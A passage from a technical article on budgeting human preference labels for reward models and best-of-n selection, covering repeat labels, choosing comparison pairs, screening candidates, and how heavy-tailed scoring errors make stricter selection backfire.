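k = sqrt((V_label/V_item) × (f/h)).

Since k must be a whole number, the developer should go from k to k + 1 labels as long as k × (k + 1) is less than (V_label/V_item) × (f/h). Suppose V_label is four times V_item and each label costs $0.50. A second label is worth buying only if the item's fixed cost, f, is above $0.25. Generating two responses to an existing prompt usually costs far less than that, so one label is enough. If a specialist has to write each prompt for $2, the developer should buy four labels per item. Raters' reading time counts toward h, because each new rater has to read the item.

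Common practice fits this. Stiennon's team usually collected one label per comparison. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has four labels per comparison, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes training on one randomly chosen label per comparison, to imitate typical data collection, and reserving the majority vote of all four for evaluation.

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tested this choice directly with a budget of 12,000 labels. They trained three models, from a simple word-averaging model to one with 750 million parameters, on four language tasks and scored each on a separate test set. For every model and task, labelling 12,000 items once gave a higher score than labelling 4,000 items three times and taking the majority label.

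They also tried a compromise. They labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items that looked most likely to be wrong. The method that worked best for finding those items chose the ones with the largest training loss, on the theory that a model has more trouble fitting a wrong label. The table shows scores for two of the tasks, averaged over the three models:

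| Training data | Detecting offensive language | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 items, majority of three labels | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 items, 1,000 of them with two extra labels | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 items with reference labels (larger budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 |

Targeted relabelling helped only slightly on these tasks, and it lowered the largest model's score on offensive language from 86.0 to 85.4. A method that estimated the pattern of label errors during training, without buying any repeats, did a little better on average. Reference labels, mostly the majority vote of three or five raters, raised the scores by less than a point, so the single labels evidently contained little noise.

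With noisier labels, the result can reverse. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits with controlled amounts of label noise. As noise increased, relabelling old examples became more important than adding new ones, because the classifiers did badly when too many labels were wrong. This contradicts the formula, which assumes that the fit averages out any amount of noise. A flexible network can memorize wrong labels, which may be why it needs cleaner ones. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Khetan and Oh in which single labels were better only when annotator quality was above a threshold.

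None of these experiments trained a reward model, so it's unclear how noisy preference labels must be before repeats help. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy runs, reward models kept improving with new comparisons even though a third of the labels were wrong, but they didn't test repeat labels. One label per comparison seems a sensible default. If raters agree only slightly more often than chance, it would be worth training one model on repeat labels and another on single labels for more comparisons before spending most of the budget.

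### Labels that compare systems

The clearest theoretical result against repeating labels concerns evaluation. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that when a budget of noisy labels is used to identify the better of two binary classifiers, it is best to collect one label for each of as many items as possible.

Their proof uses Cramér's theorem on the probability of rare averages, but arithmetic shows why the result holds for a majority vote of three. Let δ be the probability that a label is right minus the probability that it is wrong, so a flip rate of 35.2% gives δ = 0.296. Noisy labels shrink the apparent difference between the classifiers' accuracies by a factor of δ. With a majority of three labels, the factor is (3δ − δ³)/2, which is at most 1.5δ. If the classifiers are close in accuracy, the chance of identifying the better one depends on the number of items times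 the square of this factor. That product is 3δ² for three items labelled once each and at most 2.25δ² for one item labelled three times, so labelling new items is better at any noise level.

For machine translation, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) also recommend rating each translation once when the number of ratings is fixed, though they note that the answer depends on whether raters or documents contribute more noise. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, they collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, simulated many smaller studies by sampling from those ratings, and measured how often a repeat study would agree with the first about which systems were better. They also recommend that the same rater judge every system's translation of a document, so that differences in harshness affect all systems alike.

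A single label per item isn't enough if the developer also wants to measure disagreement between people. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings from distributions fitted to five datasets, including judgements of toxic comments and chatbot safety. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could reliably distinguish a model that matches human responses from a slightly altered one.

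The best number of ratings per item depended mostly on the measure. For scoring models against the most common human response, one or two ratings per item were best on four of the datasets, while the fifth, which had 12 response categories, needed 100. For comparing the full distribution of responses, the best number was between 40 and 240, because one rating gives almost no information about how opinion on an item is divided. On the toxic comments, comparing the full distribution took 1,000 ratings in total, against 2,500 for the most common response. The researchers acknowledge that they had not checked these figures by collecting new data.

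Other studies treat the number of raters as a separate budget choice. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), for example, divides a training budget between adding raters and collecting more examples from each. If the number of raters is fixed, some error remains no matter how many examples each one labels. Differences between raters then act like V_item in the formula above, with raters in place of items.

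*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies similar reasoning to benchmarks scored by AI judges, using 373,019 judgements. At every budget, a mix of items, judges and repeat runs could detect the smallest difference between systems, and the best mix used more judges at larger budgets. Adding a third judge made rankings more stable than doubling the number of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for human ratings. On a chatbot safety dataset, accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 and increased the total budget needed.

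However, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that adding judges could make rankings worse when there were few comparisons in total. Each judge then made too few comparisons for a reliable summary of that judge's preferences. With plenty of comparisons, adding judges always helped.

### Why the answers differ

Training a reward model or comparing two systems averages errors over many items. Under direct scoring, the choice depends on each candidate's score, so one large error can decide it.

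The translation ratings show how large this difference can be. Riley and colleagues measured how well two raters agreed on the order of English-Chinese translation systems, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.29 when the raters ranked the systems on a single document, but 0.85 when they ranked them on all the documents both had rated. One rating per translation is therefore enough to find the best system over many documents, but finding the best translation of one document takes more ratings of the same translations because there are no other documents to average over.

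It also matters how many items count toward the result. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) used three collections of conversations in which three annotators labelled the emotion in each utterance. Given some of the votes on one utterance, a model predicted how the whole panel would label the next. The study compared spreading the votes evenly across utterances with collecting all three votes for some utterances and none for the rest. At budgets averaging 0.5 to 2.5 votes per utterance, the even spread gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of budget and collection, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant.

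Spreading votes evenly across utterances did well because the first vote on an utterance reduces prediction error the most. In a separate test, the team predicted one annotator's label from the others' labels on the same utterance, and the second vote reduced the error only 32% to 38% as much as the first. An utterance without votes also still counts toward the average prediction error, whereas an unlabelled candidate in best-of-n can be dropped, and reducing the pool from 64 to 16 lowers a_n by only a quarter. The forecasting result is therefore not a reason to avoid repeat labels on candidates.

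Wen, Zhang and Tan also trained a model to predict which utterances would benefit most from another vote. Allocating votes by its predictions beat spreading votes evenly in all ten combinations on two of the collections, but did worse on the third, where the available features were poor predictors of which utterances needed more votes. Simple rules that favoured the most uncertain utterances gave no consistent improvement. Anyone planning to distribute labels unevenly should first test the rule on data that already has several labels per item.

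### Candidates with unequal numbers of labels

Candidates often have different numbers of labels, perhaps because some were added later or because raters skipped the long ones. Picking the highest raw average then favours candidates with the fewest labels, since their averages vary most.

Suppose the running example has 20 candidates, ten with one label each and ten with 16 each. The raw averages have a standard deviation of 2.24 in the first group and 1.12 in the second. A candidate with one label has the highest raw average about 88% of the time, and the winner's expected quality is 0.86. Choosing the highest average among the ten well-labelled candidates alone would raise it to 1.38. Including the ten poorly measured candidates makes the choice much worse, even though they are as good on average as the others.

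The Bayesian adjustment, which shrinks noisier scores more, corrects for this. If candidate i has k_i labels with average y_i, measured relative to the mean quality for the prompt, its expected quality is

y_i × k_i/(k_i + c).

With c = 4, a candidate with one label needs a raw average four times as high as a candidate with 16 labels to win. Picking the highest shrunken average gives an expected quality of 1.40, slightly higher than discarding the ten poorly measured candidates would give. The formula is still correct if the developer gave extra labels to candidates that looked promising, as long as quality and error are normally distributed and the averages include every label.

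*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the distribution of quality is unknown. Each of n boxes hides a reward of at least zero, and the chooser sees an unbiased estimate of it with normal error. The size of the error is known and differs between boxes. If the distribution of rewards were known, the best choice would be the box with the highest expected reward given its estimate. The shrinkage formula calculates this expected reward when quality is normally distributed.

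They prove that picking the highest raw estimate can be arbitrarily bad. In their construction, about 6 × log n of the n boxes have very large errors and the rest have none, so about 41 of 1,000 boxes are noisy. Suppose each box has a 1-in-1,000 chance of holding a reward of 1,000 and otherwise holds nothing, so the average reward is 1. Picking the highest estimate nearly always chooses a noisy box and earns at most 4 on average, while picking the best noiseless box earns at least 316.

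Subtracting a penalty proportional to the size of the error can fail almost as badly. A small penalty doesn't rule out the noisiest boxes, and a large one also rules out boxes with moderate errors that would have been good choices. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues construct a case with both problems, where no size of penalty works, even if the chooser sets it after seeing the estimates. Shrinkage avoids this because it multiplies the estimate instead of subtracting from it, so a very noisy estimate ends up close to zero however high it was.

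For an unknown distribution, the proposed rule is to choose a random cutoff, discard all boxes noisier than that, and pick the highest estimate among the rest. The rule needs only the order of the error sizes, so for candidates it is enough to know which have more labels. If a fixed share of the boxes has small enough errors, the rule earns at least a constant fraction of the expected maximum reward. The guaranteed fraction is only 1/80 when half the boxes qualify, so the result is more useful for contrasting this rule with the other two than for predicting the reward.

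A developer who has measured c should use shrinkage. Otherwise, requiring a minimum number of labels is a reasonable substitute if enough candidates meet it. In the example with 20 candidates, requiring at least two labels gives 1.38, nearly as good as shrinkage. If only two of the 20 had 16 labels and the rest had one, the same requirement would give 0.50, worse than the roughly 0.8 from picking the highest raw average.

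## Which responses to have compared

Best-of-n selection depends mainly on how the score ranks the few responses near the top, but randomly drawn pairs consist mostly of ordinary responses. With 64 candidates, the winner is in the top 1/64 of the model's responses by score about 64% of the time. If a developer buys one label per comparison and draws 10,000 pairs at random, only about 199 of them will include a response from the top 1%, and about one will include two.

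The highest-scoring response is often not the best one, so the best responses don't necessarily need the most labels. In the running example, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates has an average quality of 0.79, only the 79th percentile. Wen and colleagues found a result consistent with this using test sets built from responses of different true ranks. For best-of-n, accuracy on pairs of a middle-ranked and a low-ranked response best predicted how well selection would work. For reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder, accuracy on pairs of a high-ranked and a middle-ranked response was more predictive. These were test pairs, so the result is only indirect evidence about which pairs to use for training.

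The choice of which responses to compare also matters less if the reward model generalizes well, because comparisons of ordinary responses then improve its ranking of the best ones too. Random pairs are inadequate when high-scoring responses have a property that ordinary ones rarely have, such as extreme length.

### How informative one comparison is

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends comparing responses with nearly equal scores, because those comparisons give the most Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a label determines an unknown quantity. For the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores, Fisher information is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater prefers the better response. This is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and only 0.007 for a gap of 5, where the result is nearly certain in advance. The paper also proves a bound on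 the number of labels needed that depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case.

However, a reward model has to learn how much each feature of a response matters. With a single feature, the information about its weight is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in the feature)².

If the weight is 1, a label is most informative at a score gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A label there gives about seven times as much information as one at a gap of 0.5. With several features, a near-tie can still be very informative if the responses differ in ways that cancel out, such as when one is more accurate and the other is clearer.

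Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) make a similar recommendation in *Reviving The Classics*. They apply Fisher information to the last layer of a reward model, and favour comparisons that cover a wide range of features and have moderate reward differences. Their method did well against other selection methods on several open models and datasets, and comparing responses to different prompts made labelling even more efficient.

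The noisier the labels, the more it helps to compare responses that differ widely in quality. At the running example's Bradley-Terry noise scale of 1.56, the best gap in the one-feature case is 3.7 standard deviations of quality. Fewer than 1% of random pairs from one model differ by that much, so the developer would nearly always learn more from a pair with a wider gap than from a random pair.

### Strategies for choosing pairs

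Random pairs cost nothing to choose and cover the whole range of responses, so they are the baseline for any other strategy.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for labelling pairs with a small predicted margin. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities then imply a score for each response. For each prompt, the team drew eight responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and had one of the 28 possible pairs labelled by PairRM, a reward model that simulated the rater. Training on the smallest-margin pairs gave better results than training on random pairs, while training on the largest-margin pairs gave worse results than random.

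The predicted margins were a weak guide to real differences. The implied scores ordered 54% to 55% of the smallest-margin pairs correctly, and only 61% to 63% of the largest-margin pairs. Many pairs predicted to be close may therefore not have been. Yang and colleagues also counted every pair as the same amount of labelling work, although people may take longer over pairs that really are close.

A predicted tie can mean that two responses are equally good, or that the labels so far don't determine which is better. Training several reward models helps distinguish these cases. If all of them give the first response a 50% chance of winning, another label will probably change little. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, one label is strong evidence about which half is right. The usual rule is therefore to buy labels for the pairs where the models' predictions differ most.

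The evidence for disagreement-based selection is weak. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested it on simulated control tasks. When crowdsourced human labels replaced the simulated ones, no method learned the preferences well, and none did better with disagreement-based selection than with random selection.

Another strategy is to compare the current best-of-n winner with a random response to the same prompt. Every label then tests a response that best-of-n would return. If high-scoring responses have a fault that the reward model misses, they will lose some of these comparisons, and the model can learn from the losses. Comparing two high-scoring responses would show which is better, but not whether both are worse than average.

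The winners change as the reward model improves, so a developer can also buy labels in rounds and choose new pairs after each one. Yang and colleagues divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds and tried increasing, equal and decreasing round sizes. In that order, the final models beat GPT-4's answers 19.1%, 19.6% and 19.4% of the time with PairRM as judge, and 12.1%, 13.1% and 13.5% of the time with GPT-4 as judge. Increasing sizes did worst with both judges, but the differences between equal and decreasing sizes are too small to choose between them.

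### Recent tests against random pairs

The most informative recent comparison is by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt they generated responses with 30 open models, predicted each response's score and its uncertainty with an ensemble, and chose one pair for an AI judge to label. They then trained a new reward model on the resulting dataset and, separately, a language model with DPO. The table shows improvements over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1:

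| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two responses that could each be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| One that could be the best, one that could be the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Best and worst, after judging all 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| Always the same large and small model | +0.100 | +0.137 |

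Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was no better than choosing at random, and comparing two strong responses was clearly worse. Pairs with a large predicted gap did best. Always comparing the same two models produced a poor reward model, which the team attributes to a lack of variety.

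For best-of-n, active selection saved about a third of the labels. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. The paper's headline saving of five sixths is for DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs. The experiments used DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection first chose the prompts where the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implied margins. Each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. The main benefit was that active selection protected one 2-billion-parameter model from occasional collapse. With random pairs, that model's average accuracy on standard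 benchmarks fell by 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with another, and varied hugely between runs, while with active selection it hardly changed.

These experiments gave conflicting results about large margins, probably because the margins measured different things. Melikidze's 30 models differed widely in ability, so a large predicted gap usually reflected a real difference. Yang's and Oh's teams drew responses from one model and relied on that model's own implied scores. Best-of-n also draws from one model but uses a separately trained reward model, so it partly resembles each set-up. None of the three studies used human labels.

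Random pairs are still a sensible default. For a reward model, the best evidence supports large-gap pairs. Comparing the winner with a random response should produce similar pairs if the score is reasonably accurate, but these studies didn't test that directly.

### Pairs built from the best of several

Many developers build training pairs by drawing several candidates, having a rater or judge pick the best, and pairing it with the worst or a random other candidate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what Bradley-Terry training learns from such pairs if the rater always picks correctly. N is the number of candidates drawn for each training pair, which need not equal n, the number of responses the noisy score picks from.

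The result is simplest when the rejected response is a separate random draw. A response's learned score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to appear as the preferred response than as the rejected one. Let u be the share of the model's responses that are worse than this one. As before, picking the best of N makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely to appear, so its score is

(N − 1) × log u + constant.

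If the rejected response is the worst of a separate N draws, the score is

(N − 1) × log(u/(1 − u)) + constant.

Both scores rise with u, so they rank responses correctly. When the two compared responses come from the same N candidates, as they usually do, there is no such formula, but what the model learns approaches these results as N grows.

A larger N spreads the scores further apart, so an estimation error is less likely to reverse two of them. How much this helps among the top responses depends on how the rejected response is chosen. With N = 16, the first formula puts a response at the 99th percentile only 0.15 above one at the 98th, while the second puts it 10.5 above. Pairing the best with the worst therefore looks better suited to best-of-n. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments, this pairing was more accurate with few pairs and about equally accurate with many.

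A large N makes the pairs too similar. Nearly all of them contain an excellent response, and few compare two middling ones. In simulations with a known reward, a larger N was more accurate when there were few training pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

In a test with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a reward model standing in for true quality, N = 2 eventually matched larger values of N but never beat them. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 responses generated per pair gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 run needed only half as many responses in total. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generation is the bottleneck.

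That advice counts each finished pair as one label, although finding the best of 16 responses takes more work than comparing two. The paper gives an upper bound of log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 pairs would therefore need 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Using N = 16 saves money only if picking the best response costs less than four ordinary comparisons. That may be true of images, which people can judge at a glance, but probably not of long answers. A developer who runs a tournament can also train on the comparisons from its earlier rounds.

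The choice of candidates matters as well as their number. In the formulas, two responses' scores are further apart when more of the candidate pool lies between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 by varying how often responses from different score ranges appeared. On a safety dataset, adding lower-scoring responses improved accuracy most, and adding higher-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On grade-school mathematics, adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy. Their explanation is that the important distinctions were between harmful and acceptable answers, and between plausible mistakes and correct solutions, so extra excellent responses didn't help.

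### Screening candidates before labelling them

Under direct scoring, labels on candidates with little chance of winning are mostly wasted. A developer who has a cheap score can use it to pick finalists and collect labels on those.

Suppose a reward model with an accuracy of 0.5 scores 64 candidates, and the developer can afford 64 labels with c = 4. The developer keeps the top few candidates, divides the labels equally among them and combines each finalist's score with its labels. If s = 1 and the errors in the score and the labels are independent, the gains are approximately:

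| Finalists | Labels each | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.54 |

Choosing by the reward model alone would gain 1.17, and the best equal split of 64 labels without a reward model gains 1.25. Screening down to eight finalists gains 1.82, which is 93% of the gain from giving all 64 candidates eight labels each, with an eighth as many labels.

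The two sources can be combined by weighting each by the inverse of its error variance. A candidate whose reward-model score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality of 0.5 × z, with an error variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The average of eight labels has an error variance of 4/8 = 0.5. If z is 2 and the labels average 1.5, the combined estimate is (1.0/0.75 + 1.5/0.5)/(1/0.75 + 1/0.5) = 1.3. Choosing among the eight finalists by their labels alone is simpler and almost as good, with a gain of 1.80.

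Screening also loses little if the reward model is useless. The eight finalists would then be a random sample, and the gain would be 1.16 instead of 1.25. The loss is larger if high-scoring responses share a serious fault, because the winner must come from the finalists. Including a few random candidates among the finalists gives some protection.

The developer can also label in several rounds, dropping weak responses after each one. Statisticians call this best-arm identification, where each option is an "arm", as on a slot machine. A standard method measures every remaining option to a given precision, drops those clearly behind the leader, then doubles the precision and repeats. The number of measurements needed to rule out an option scales with the inverse square of its gap from the best, so halving the gap quadruples the number.

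Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, use cheap predictions to reduce the number of measurements. Let X be a costly measurement of an option and Y a cheap prediction for the same case, both with a variance of 1. If w is the correlation between X and Y over repeated measurements of that option, the adjusted measurement is

X − w × (Y − average Y).

It has the same mean as X, but its variance is 1 − w², and the number of measurements needed falls in the same proportion. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the measurements and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%. In practice w is unknown, and overestimating it would make the method stop too early, so Ma and colleagues use a cautious upper limit on the remaining variance. In simulations with this limit, the method needed more measurements than ignoring the predictions when w was zero, and began to save measurements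 when w was about 0.4.

They also tested it on the choice between two pricing rules for car loans, simulating customers' decisions with a model fitted to real applications. Without predictions, the test needed 105,200 customers on average. Predictions from GPT-5.5, given examples in its prompt, reduced that number by 9.1%. Predictions from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced it by 50.5%, and those from a specialized model for tabular data reduced it by 61.4%. Every version picked the better rule in all 3,000 runs.

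This method is better suited to choosing between systems than between candidate responses. The correlation w is between repeated measurements of one option, whereas the accuracy r is measured across candidates. Repeated labels on one response differ only because of the raters, so the method would need a way to predict which raters are harsh. When the options are whole systems, each measurement can use a different prompt, and it is much easier to predict which prompts are hard. Even the best version needed about 40,600 customers to meet the formal guarantee, so simple screening is more practical for one prompt and 64 labels.

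### Keeping some random pairs

Concentrating training labels on the best responses could make the reward model worse at recognizing bad ones. The model will still have to score every candidate, and a single bad response with a very high score can be selected over all the good ones. Melikidze and colleagues got poor results from comparing two strong responses, which suggests that this risk is real.

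Choosing pairs by their text or predicted scores doesn't change how a rater would judge a pair. If a reward model could represent true quality exactly, enough labels would make it accurate whichever pairs the developer chose, as long as the comparisons covered all the relevant features. Real reward models are approximations that fit best where they have the most data, so the choice of pairs affects which errors remain. Selecting pairs by their labels, for example by discarding those on which raters disagree, can bias even a model capable of representing true quality exactly.

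Mixing in random pairs is a simple precaution. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels and picks the highest-scoring of n = 64 responses. They use half the labels on random pairs and half on comparing the current winner with a random response. About 3,400 comparisons would then include a response in the top 1/64 by score, against 310 if all the pairs were random. Halving the number of random pairs loses only a little quality if the dataset is large, because the last doubling of that data adds little.

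The developer can also reweight the comparisons to imitate a random sample. Each pair's weight is its chance of appearing in a random sample divided by its chance under the selection rule. With the half-and-half mix, no weight can exceed 2, so no small group of labels can dominate the fit. Without the random half, reweighting would fail because the winner of 64 is almost never below the median, so comparisons between two below-median responses would be missing. Full reweighting may also be undesirable, since it removes the extra emphasis on top responses that the developer paid for.

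The developer can also use the random pairs to estimate the label-noise ratio c, which near-ties would greatly overstate.

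## When errors are heavy-tailed

The formula r × s × a_n assumes normal errors, which almost never exceed five standard deviations. If much larger errors occur even occasionally, the highest of many scores is probably due to one of them, and the selected response may be no better than a random one.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines this to mean that exp(t × x) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Normal errors are far from meeting this condition. The Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves back to back, just misses it. Student's t distribution meets it because P(error > x) falls only as a power of x, roughly x^(−α). The exponent α is called the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail.

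The next table compares three error distributions with the same standard deviation.

| Error distribution | Chance of an error above 5 standard deviations | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1 in 10^23 |
| Laplace | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Student's t, α = 3 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 4,800 |

All three give the same accuracy r, so a developer who measures only r cannot tell them apart. If α is 2 or less, the error variance is infinite and r is undefined.

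### Where extreme errors come from

The error in a yes-or-no label is bounded, so it cannot be heavy-tailed, and extreme errors must have another source. If k raters each say whether a response is acceptable, one careless rater changes the share of yes votes by at most 1/k.

One source of heavy-tailed errors is the step that converts labels to scores. Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit. If each response has its own score, a response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always makes those wins more likely. A reward model avoids this by scoring features that responses share, but it can still give a very high score to a response unlike anything in its training data.

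Gross mistakes also cause heavy-tailed errors, such as when a rater types 95 instead of 59 or a judge's verdict is attached to the wrong response. A scale from 0 to 100 also limits the size of an error, but if the scores of ordinary candidates have a standard deviation of 3 points, a slip of 36 points is an error of 12 standard deviations.

A language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many responses, so their scores cannot, strictly speaking, be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

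### Why the tail decides the outcome

Suppose half of a model's responses are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. The score's errors have a standard deviation of 1. A good response needs an error of 4 to score 5, and a bad one needs an error of 5. The chance that a response scoring 5 is good depends on how much more common errors of 4 are than errors of 5. Errors of 4 are 90 times as common if the errors are normal, 4.1 times as common if they are Laplace, and 2.3 times as common if they follow a Student's t distribution with α = 3.

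| Score | Chance that the response is good: normal error | Laplace | Student's t, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |

With Student's t errors, a score of 2 is better evidence of quality than a score of 10.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded quality and independent errors. As n grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the best possible if the errors are normal, levels off somewhere between the average and the best if they are Laplace, and returns to the average if they follow a Student's t distribution. Adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected quality if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. For any other error distribution, there is some mix of good and bad responses in which a higher score sometimes means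 lower expected quality.

The tail index also largely determines the best n. When half the responses are right and half wrong, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 for α = 1, 11 for α = 3 and 22 to 24 for α = 5. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these numbers, although it lowers the gain at the best n. Well beyond the best n, the winner's advantage over a random response shrinks as n^(−1/α), so with α = 3 it halves each time n grows eightfold.

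### Simulations and real failures

To test the theory, Gui and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 candidates in 162 settings. They combined three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six levels of accuracy from 0.5 to 0.95, and drew 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination.

| Distribution of quality | Quality clearly fell before n = 512 | Levelled off or unclear | Highest at n = 512 |
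|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Two values | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Normal | 17 | 6 | 31 |

The results for uniformly distributed quality, which the theory covers directly, agreed with it. The chosen response's quality fell at every level of accuracy when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with α of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6, and never fell with normal or Laplace errors. It also kept rising with α = 30, although in theory it must eventually return to average. At n = 512 the factor n^(−1/30) is still 0.81, so even a test with 512 candidates can miss a mildly heavy tail. Declines were rarer with normally distributed quality, which has no upper limit and so can produce some of the extreme scores itself.

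Higher accuracy delayed the decline and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With α = 2.5 and uniform quality, raising r from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

Normal errors can do even more damage when they are largest on bad responses, as the earlier example with two kinds of response showed. At a high enough score S, a difference in error variance outweighs any difference in quality, because the log-density of a normal error contains the term −S²/(2 × error variance), while the effect of quality grows only in proportion to S. Errors that were largest on the best responses did no such harm in six simulations, where quality was highest at n = 512 every time.

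Real failures have been rare, and heavy tails may not explain them. Of the six reward models that failed on programming tasks, four ranked a correct program above an incorrect one less than half the time (39% to 48%). A score that inaccurate selects badly whether or not its errors are heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues had only 32 candidates per prompt and did not try to estimate tail indexes.

The highest-scoring incorrect programs tended to look polished. They were typically 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to include documentation, but less likely to include examples or checks. Whether a high score indicated correctness also depended on which model wrote the programs. The eighth of programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when a Llama 3 model wrote them, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

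In a separate test, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of about 1,800 mathematics problems, both with and without the question. Accuracy clearly fell in only one of the 16 combinations. When an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model scored answers to the harder problems without the question, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. When a placeholder replaced the question, the fall was under one point and could easily have been chance, so the unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing question.

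### When quality is heavy-tailed too

A few responses may be far better than the rest, so an extreme score could be genuine. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed this case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call the law weak when further selection on the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful.

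If quality and error both have power-law tails, a very high score usually comes from a very large value of just one of them, typically the one with the heavier tail. When quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates approaches 1, and stricter selection works better. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, that correlation becomes negative. Kwa and colleagues similarly find that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises.

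Selection can be very strict before it starts to do harm. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the error had a heavier tail than quality (a tail index of 2.5, against 6 for quality), but its standard deviation was only 1/256 of quality's. Harm began only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

They also warn that selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. This looks much too cautious as practical advice. At a correlation of 0.95, their rule would limit selection to the top 33%, whereas with α = 2.5 Gui and colleagues found the best result at n = 32, or roughly the top 3%.

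In their worst case, the error's tail is heavier for worse responses, and expected quality can fall without limit even when the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality. A developer who checked only the mean and variance would miss the problem. The difference in tails can be slight. In their construction, the error's tail index is 4 for the best responses and approaches 3 for the worst.

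A small simulation in the same paper has the same form as best-of-n selection. It drew 100,000 settings for a recommendation algorithm and scored each by a simulated user's satisfaction. The score underestimated how addictive the recommendations were, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The highest-scoring setting had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting reached 56,539.

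### Why best-of-n fails more gradually than training

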